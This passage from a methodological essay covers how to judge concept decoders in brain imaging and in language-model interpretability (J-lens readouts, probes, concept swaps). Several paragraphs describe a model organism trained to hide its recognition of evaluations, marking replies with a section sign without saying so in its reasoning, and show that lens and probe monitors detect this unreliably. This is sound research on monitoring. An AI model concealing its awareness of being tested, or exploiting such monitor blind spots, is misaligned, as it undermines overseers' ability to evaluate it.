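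When a decoder is guessing, its median rank accuracy is a less precise measure than its mean. The median's standard error for 60 nouns is approximately 1/(2√60), or 0.065, and matching the mean's precision would take three times as many nouns. A median of 0.6 from one participant is weak evidence, while a mean of 0.6 is fairly good evidence. The standard error formulas for the mean and median apply only to a guessing decoder. For a decoder that works, a researcher can estimate the error by repeatedly drawing 60 nouns at random from the original 60, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the score each time.

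For exact hits on the short list of 60 candidates, guessing produces an average of nine in 540 trials, with a standard deviation of about three. Twelve or more would turn up about one time in five, so the 12 that Palatucci and colleagues observed could easily be due to chance. On the long list of 941 candidates, guessing produces about 0.6 hits on average. The probability of 26 or more is below one in 10³⁰, so luck is not a serious explanation.

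Both calculations wrongly treat the trials as independent guesses. The nine participants saw the same nouns, so a noun unusually close to the average prediction could produce nine hits, one for each participant, and three such nouns would produce 27. This could make the 26 hits on the long list look like stronger evidence than they are, although the variety in the lists of neighbours is evidence against this being the full explanation.

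On the short list, the error probably goes the other way. An uninformative version of this decoder would favor the training nouns instead of guessing evenly among the 60, so it would probably average fewer than nine hits, and 12 may be better than it looks. A permutation test that retrained the decoder on shuffled labels would show how many hits to expect in each case.

### Nouns and participants as separate sources of variation

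A result can fail to generalise to other people, other words, or both. With the human-rated features, the nine participants' two-way scores have a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points, so their mean of 80.9% has a standard error of 2.2 points. The standard error is a good estimate of how much the mean would vary if we scanned nine different people with the same 60 nouns, but it doesn't measure how much the mean would vary with 60 different nouns.

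Scanning more people cannot settle that question, because it does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of nouns. If the nouns' true scores, averaged over a very large number of participants, still had a standard deviation of 0.2, that uncertainty would be 0.2/√60, or 0.026. Nouns did differ in this way in the 2009 study, where the same ones ranked poorly for participant after participant.

The comparison between feature sets has the same limitation. All nine participants had higher scores with the human-rated features than with the corpus features. If the two sets were equally good and participants were independent, this would happen by chance once in 512 times. This is strong evidence that the human-rated features work better for these nouns, but the 218 questions may suit these nouns better than verbs or abstract ideas.

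Psychologists call the remedy treating stimuli as a random factor. The statistical model includes separate sources of variation for participants and items, so its margin of error covers new samples of both. In the title of a 2012 paper on social psychology, Judd, Westfall and Kenny called the failure to do this "pervasive but largely ignored". Work on language models has begun to cite their paper, including *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026).

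In lens tests, the prompts correspond to the nouns, and ten rewordings of the spider question provide much less evidence than ten separate questions. A permutation test should keep these groups intact. If nine participants saw "bear", the researcher should give all nine "bear" images the same wrong label in each shuffle. Shuffling each participant separately would ignore the difficulty shared by images of the same noun and make the result look more certain than it is.

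### An average above chance

A significant mean shows that the decoder gets information from some of the states, but not necessarily from most of them. Suppose a decoder always ranks the correct noun first for nine of 60 nouns and guesses on the other 51. Its expected mean rank accuracy is (9 × 1 + 51 × 0.5)/60, or 0.575, which is two standard errors above chance. The result would usually be close to or beyond the conventional threshold for significance, even though the decoder guesses on 85% of the nouns.

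To count the nouns a decoder handles, researchers have to test each noun separately, with repeated measurements. With one image from each of nine participants, the mean for a single noun has a standard error of 0.096 at chance, so a noun would need a mean of about 0.66 to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. But three of 60 nouns would pass by luck, and preventing this would take a threshold of about 0.8. Many nouns that the decoder handles moderately well would fall below that threshold, so the number that pass is only a lower estimate.

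Results by group are easier to obtain and can correct a misleading average. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* used words in the J-lens readout to predict whether a model would write a particular marker in its reply. With an extended word list, the median area under the ROC curve across four benchmarks was 0.717, where guessing gives 0.5. The individual values were 0.821, 0.777, 0.657 and 0.516. The lens therefore predicted the marker well on two benchmarks but no better than guessing on the last, where the 95% interval ran from 0.454 to 0.578. With the word list Anthropic had used, the median was 0.531, and only two of the four intervals lay entirely above 0.5.

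## What a good rank does and does not establish

Suppose "spider" ranks near the top of the lens readout when a model reads the prompt about the animal that spins webs. Getting from this rank to the conclusion that the model represents spiders takes several steps:

1. The target ranks high.
2. Baselines do not explain the rank.
3. The state therefore carries information about the target.
4. That information separates the target from similar concepts.
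5. The model uses the information.
6. The model therefore represents the target.

A ranking test measures only the first of these. The information, identification and use claims (steps 3 to 5) each need separate evidence, because each can be false even when everything above it in the list is true.

### From a high rank to information

A very good rank doesn't require an accurate prediction. Suppose three words have the true positions −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and a decoder predicts −3, 0 and 3. Each prediction is closest to the correct word, so every target ranks first. But the decoder's total squared error is 8, whereas guessing 0 for all three words would give an error of only 2.

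The mismatch that Minnema and Herbelot found in real data persisted when they averaged the predictions of decoders trained on different participants. Mean rank accuracy rose to 0.91 and joint pairwise accuracy to 0.93, but the averaged predictions had a slightly larger squared error than a constant guess of the average, and their overlap with the correct neighbours was only 0.11. Minnema and Herbelot therefore advise caution about early claims of success in brain decoding.

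Their criticism applies to the claim that a decoder has recovered a word's meaning, including how the word relates to others. It doesn't undermine the information claim, since they themselves conclude that the predictions contain enough information to recover the word labels.

*Cross-Modal Cloze Task* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) raises two other objections to pairwise scoring. The first is practical, since a pairwise decoder has to work through every pair in the test set to name a word. The second is that even a perfect pairwise decoder may do badly when it has to pick one word from a list. This can happen with joint pairwise accuracy, where a well-predicted word can make up for a badly predicted one, but not when the decoder judges one brain image at a time, because a target that beats every distractor then ranks first.

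In the task they propose instead, the decoder gets a brain image and a sentence with the word missing. The image for "carrot", for example, comes with "the ___ is his favorite vegetable". The language model BERT fills the gap using features predicted from the image. For the 60 nouns from the 2008 study, its first choice was correct 31.1% of the time. But BERT scored 27.5% from the sentence alone, and 24.8% when the researchers gave it features from the wrong brain images, so the correct image added about four to six percentage points. For the 180 words of Pereira and colleagues, it raised accuracy only from 26.0% to 27.6%. Without these comparisons, the 31.1% would be weak support for the information claim.

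Zou and colleagues also make the case for held-out ranking over fixed-label classifiers, since nobody can collect brain images for every word people use.

Held-out ranking also supports a stronger version of the information claim. A classifier trained on scans for "bear" can succeed by recognising anything those scans have in common, such as the response to the drawing shown with the word. A decoder trained without scans for "bear" has to rely on something it learned from other words that also applies to bears, though this may be as coarse as the difference between animals and tools.

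When the candidates in a held-out test include training words, the success rate from guessing among all of them may be too low a baseline. When Zou and colleagues ranked 60 nouns with a plain nearest-neighbour search, the held-out noun came first 1.1% of the time, slightly below the 1.7% expected from guessing. They raised this to 22.8% by representing the prediction and each candidate by its similarities to the training words. Part of the improvement may come from a bias against training words, because each has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself, a value that neither the prediction nor a held-out word is likely to have. A decoder that could rule out the 48 training words but do nothing else would be right 8% of the time by guessing among the other 12, so 8% is a safer baseline here than 1.7%.

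### From information to a particular concept

A state can carry information about a target without distinguishing it from similar concepts, so a decoder that identifies only the target's category can reach a rank accuracy of 0.95. Ranking first in a whole vocabulary is better evidence that the state represents the specific concept, since a lens that ranks "spider" first also ranks it above "ant" and "beetle". But the lens may tend to rank "spider" above "ant" regardless of the state.

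A near-neighbour choice can rule out the possibility that a lens favours one concept regardless of the prompt. The researcher takes one prompt about spiders and one about ants, and checks whether "spider" scores higher than "ant" on the first and lower on the second. A lens that always preferred "spider" would fail on the second prompt. Concept Lens often failed a test of this kind on pairs of concepts that begin with the same token.

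The result holds only for the neighbours tested. A decoder that can tell spiders from ants may be unable to tell spiders from scorpions. A model doesn't need that distinction to answer the question about legs, because scorpions have eight legs too.

A representation of a broad concept such as "animals" may cover only part of it. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a representation is exclusive, meaning that it contains only the intended concept, and complete, meaning that it contains all of it. A good rank for "dog" is not evidence of either property. The test takes sample points from a proposed representation of "animals", writes them into a model and examines the text the model produces. The text should always mention animals if the representation is exclusive, and across many samples it should include more than just mammals if the representation is complete.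 None of the ten methods tested for finding such representations, on six concepts and four models, consistently steered the model better than an ordinary prompt.

### Ranking concepts and ranking states

A ranking test usually compares the scores of many concepts for one state to find which concept fits best. Someone who monitors a model for one concept, such as deception, needs to compare that concept's scores across many states to find where it is present. This invented example shows both comparisons on the same scores.

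| State recorded from a text about | Score for "spider" | Score for "Mars" | Score for "orange" |
|---|---|---|---|
| spiders | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mars | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| oranges | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

In every row, the correct concept has the highest score, so the mean rank accuracy is 1. But in the "spider" column, the text about spiders has the lowest score, so using this column to find texts about spiders would be worse than guessing. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) for each column is 0 for "spider", 0.5 for "Mars" and 1 for "orange". Some states produce higher scores for every word, which doesn't affect the ranking within a row but makes scores unreliable to compare between rows.

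A word's score can also be informative without a good rank. In the MEG work described earlier, some words never reached the top ten, but their scores still helped show when a listener heard them.

An average over many targets is even weaker evidence about one concept, since it can be high even when the decoder has no information about "dog". Reporting the rank of "dog" separately would reveal that failure, but we would still need to know how "dog" scores when the person is thinking about something else.

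*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* addresses the second kind of question for one concept, being under evaluation. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its reply whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. They used the sign to label each prompt, then scored the model's state just before its reasoning began by how strongly the J-lens favoured words about evaluation over words about deployment.

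The best lens readout's AUCs ranged from 0.516 to 0.821, so its usefulness depended heavily on which states the researchers compared. One of the trained probes varied even more, scoring 0.931 on BBH (reasoning problems) but 0.477 on WildChat (real conversations with users).

The BBH scores could also be explained by the first word of the prompt, which was either "Answer" or "Make". That word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Neither the lens (0.777) nor the probe did better, so neither result shows that the method detected a concept of evaluation.

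The researchers conclude that none of the methods they tested is reliable. The sign is an imperfect label, since the model learned it in training and rarely used it on some kinds of task, even when told it was being tested. A low AUC could therefore be partly due to the label. Even so, a user can't rely on the lens to tell whether a model has recognised a particular test.

### When the correct answer may be missing

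An AUC doesn't determine how high a score must be before we accept that a concept is present. In absent-target tests, face recognition researchers use a threshold for this decision and judge it by two rates that Phillips and colleagues define. The detection and identification rate is the share of people in the gallery whom the system ranks first with a score that passes the threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of people outside the gallery for whom anyone in the gallery gets a score that passes the threshold.

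Suppose a brain decoder ranks the correct noun first for 100 images whose nouns are in the candidate list. We then test it on 100 images whose nouns are not. With a loose acceptance threshold, it accepts 90 of the first group and raises 40 false alarms on the second. With a strict threshold, it accepts 50 and raises five. The ordinary rank accuracy is 1 at both thresholds, so it could not have predicted the number of false alarms.

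A longer list of candidates makes false alarms more common. If each wrong candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others, a false alarm occurs for 0.6% of states with 60 candidates and 9% with 941. With a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, an average of about 25 wrong tokens pass per state. A researcher who looks only for "spider" avoids this problem, but if they search all 6,300 states of a 100-token prompt, they still have a 47% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the states are independent.

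A lens's ranking can lack a correct answer because the concept has no token of its own, or because the model isn't representing any unspoken concept. The lens still ranks some word first. Converting the scores to probabilities doesn't help, since the probabilities add up to 1 whether or not any word fits.

In the sentence-copying experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, the trials without an instruction work like a false-alarm test, which the lens passed. But the researchers found that merely mentioning a concept could bring it into the readout almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on which states are tested, and a lens that gives no false alarms on unrelated text may give many on text that mentions the concept in passing.

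How much a false-alarm rate matters also depends on how common the concept is. On WildChat, the model trained to use the section sign did so in 14.8% of its replies. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the lens, with its AUC of 0.821, would catch about half of these cases at a 10% false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 prompts, it would flag about 75 correctly and 85 wrongly.

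### Whether decodable means represented

The steps so far concern what an observer can learn from a state, whereas the use claim concerns what the brain or model does with the information. Many neuroscientists have inferred such use from decoding alone. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) calls this inference the "decoder's dictum", which treats successful decoding of information from neural activity as strong evidence that the activity represents it.

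Ritchie and colleagues argue that the dictum is false. Philosophers already accept that representing something takes more than carrying information about it. Ritchie and colleagues add that researchers rarely know which information a decoder relies on, so they can't assume that the brain relies on the same information.

Their main example is the primary visual cortex (V1), where neurons respond to the orientation of lines. Decoders can tell orientations apart from fMRI scans of this area, even though a typical voxel is too large to resolve the columns of neurons that share a preferred orientation. The decoder might use slight imbalances in how the voxels sample these columns, large-scale biases in V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the image. So although V1 does represent orientation, the decoder may be succeeding for another reason.

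Decoding can also point to the wrong region. Researchers can decode motion more reliably from the brain area V1 than from MT+, even though most neurons in MT+ respond to the direction of motion and fewer than half in V1 do.

The usual defence of the dictum is that most decoders are linear. A neuron could compute a similar weighted sum of its inputs, so whatever a linear decoder can extract should also be available to the rest of the brain. But the decoder adds up voxels, which no part of the brain receives as input.

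The defence works better for language models, because a lens reads the same vector that the later layers receive. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that information in a decodable format may not count as a representation if nothing passes it on to other parts of the system. Language models easily meet this condition because the residual stream passes everything on, but later layers need not respond to the particular direction that a lens or probe reads.

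Harding's 2023 paper *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* sets out three criteria for when a language model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises these criteria as information, use and misrepresentation.

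The third criterion has no counterpart in most ranking tests. Suppose a model mistakes the animal that spins webs for an ant, "ant" ranks first in the lens, and the model answers "6". A ranking test counts this as a failure because the target was "spider". But ants have six legs, so "ant" explains the wrong answer, which is good evidence that the readout reflects something the model uses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a small network that judges whether two pairs of items match. If an internal variable wrongly registers two faces as having the same expression, that error can explain the network's wrong label.

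*Representation in large language models* objects that Harding's criteria tie a representation to one task, so a state could represent "Spanish" for one question and not for another. It argues that this makes claims about representation less general and less explanatory. The same paper rejects misrepresentation as a requirement for diagnosing a representation, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* considers it redundant for beliefs. None of these papers drops the requirement of use, so they mainly disagree about what else to require.

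Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by removing information about it from the model's internal state. The researcher finds the directions from which a probe can read the property, deletes them and runs the rest of the model. If performance drops, the model may have been using the property. The deletion could also have removed related information or damaged the state in general, so the researcher needs to delete an equal number of random directions for comparison. If performance doesn't drop, the model may still have a copy of the information that the probe missed.

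### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues tested the use claim by replacing concepts instead of only deleting them. To swap "spider" for "ant", they take the J-lens vectors of both words, **v**ₛ and **v**ₜ, as the columns of a matrix *V*. They first compute how much of each vector the state *h* contains:

*c* = *V*⁺*h*

Here *V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*, which allows for overlap between the two vectors. They then exchange the two numbers in *c* and write the difference back into the state:

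*h*_new = *h* + *V*(swap(*c*) − *c*)

If the two vectors were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the state (5, 1, 2) would become (1, 5, 2). Everything unrelated to the two vectors stays the same. A state that contained both vectors equally would not change, so a successful swap also confirms that the original state contained more of one word's vector than the other's.

In the main experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used 50 two-step questions. For each one, they swapped the unspoken concept for a random one from the same category at every token position. A swap succeeded only if the model's top answer became the correct one for the replacement concept. General damage to the model would rarely produce that answer. The table also includes two follow-up experiments.

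| Experiment | What the researchers swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 two-step questions | J-lens vectors, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| | J-lens vectors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| | J-lens vectors, Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| 90 two-step questions | J-lens vectors | 60% |
| | The part of a probe that J-lens vectors can reconstruct | 61% |
| | The rest of the probe | 28% |
| | The rest of the probe, with the J-lens part held fixed | 6% |
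| 16 kinds of question, 192 swaps | J-lens vectors | 40% |
| | J-lens vectors at double strength | 53% |

Swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If swapping the animals worked only because the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", and the vector for "ant" some of "6", both kinds of swap should work at the same depth.

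The second experiment checked whether the directions the lens reads matter more than others. The researchers built a probe for each unspoken concept from prompts with varied hints and questions about it. J-lens vectors could reconstruct only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping that part worked as often as swapping the J-lens vectors. Swapping the rest of the probe worked less than half as often, and hardly at all when the researchers stopped it from changing the J-lens part in later layers. A direction can therefore be easy to decode and account for much of a concept's variance but have little effect on the answer.

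The third experiment tested whether different computations use the same vector. For instance, the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and all the answers changed to the correct ones for China. Across the 16 kinds of question, most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the part of its state that the lens reads, or represent them along directions that don't match the number tokens. A failed swap therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't use the concept.

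### The same readout with and without an effect

An experiment with passages in various languages most clearly shows the difference between a concept's rank and the model's use of it. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in four tasks. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the part of the prompt that contained the question.

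The model's answer changed to French when it was asked which language the passage was in, and from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked to name a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when the passage switched to French partway through. Results were similar across eight passages.

The swap didn't change the passage, so a model continuing the text could still have identified the language from it. But the passage was also available when the model had to name an author, and that answer did change. A good rank for "Spanish" therefore couldn't show which tasks depended on the model's internal representation of Spanish.

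A model can also use information that ranks poorly. To continue a text with lines of equal width, a model has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. While it did so, numbers were almost entirely absent from the top of the lens readout. When the model was asked for the count, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer.

This limits what researchers can conclude when a concept is missing from the readout. When words such as "false" became less prominent after training, Sutradhar and Roger concluded only that the lens does not surface evidence that the model thinks the fact is false. The model might still represent the falsehood in a form the lens doesn't read.

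### An outside review of the swaps

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he says the evidence persuaded him that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He found the swaps more convincing than the readouts.

Nanda thinks it unlikely that Claude skips the intermediate step when it answers two-step questions. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could combine a general "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital city and arrive at Paris without working out "France" as a separate step. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should be about equally effective. In Claude, swapping the country worked much better at intermediate layers.

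His own replication on Qwen 3.6 27B was less clear on this point. He and two colleagues found that swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. He suspects their questions were too easy and contained too many closely related pairs, such as France and Paris. That is plausible, but it means his replication doesn't independently confirm the best evidence against the rival explanation.

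Other results were mixed. The multilingual experiments replicated for both readouts and swaps, as did the readouts for misspelled words. Swaps had only a weak effect on what the model reported it was thinking of. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed to replicate, although Nanda had found the original versions among the hardest to explain otherwise. He says experimental error or a weaker model could be responsible. Because the team had to write new test questions, these failures are not strong evidence against the original results, but the findings may not hold for every model.

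Nanda expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. He recommends it mainly for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour, and is less confident that it can confirm them. This fits the evidence on ranks. An unexpected word near the top of the list is a good reason to investigate, but the investigation has to include the baselines and interventions that the readout lacks.

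He also warns about experiments in which the model writes a long reply after an intervention. Suppressing the word "fake" inside a model makes it less likely to write "fake", and the missing word can change everything it writes afterwards. The altered text could then change the model's behaviour even if the internal concept played no direct part in the decision. The two-step questions avoid this problem because the researchers examine only the next word.

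A successful intervention can still leave unclear what concept a direction represents. Nanda's team found Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" in Qwen's readout for ambiguous sentences. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise puns and rhymes. The tokens might reflect an attempt to resolve the ambiguity, or just confusion, and the steering might have partly damaged the model. The intervention shows that the direction affects behaviour, but the English description of the direction is still the researchers' interpretation.

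### How the tests relate to the three claims

The four kinds of test support different parts of the argument. Each entry assumes a good result and suitable baselines.

| Test | Information: the state carries information about the target | Identification: the state separates the target from similar concepts | Use: the model uses the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ranking | Strong support, and evidence that the decoder generalises to new concepts | Weak support, because knowing the category may be enough | No direct support |
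| Near-neighbour choice | Strong support | Strong support, but only for the neighbours tested | No direct support |
| Absent-target test | Strong support, if scores pass the threshold much more often when the target is present | Strong support, if the states without the target contain similar concepts | No direct support |
| Intervention | Support from a swap, which needs a difference in the original state; little from adding a concept that may not have been there | Support, if swapping similar concepts produces the correct answer for each | Strong support for the tasks and layers tested |
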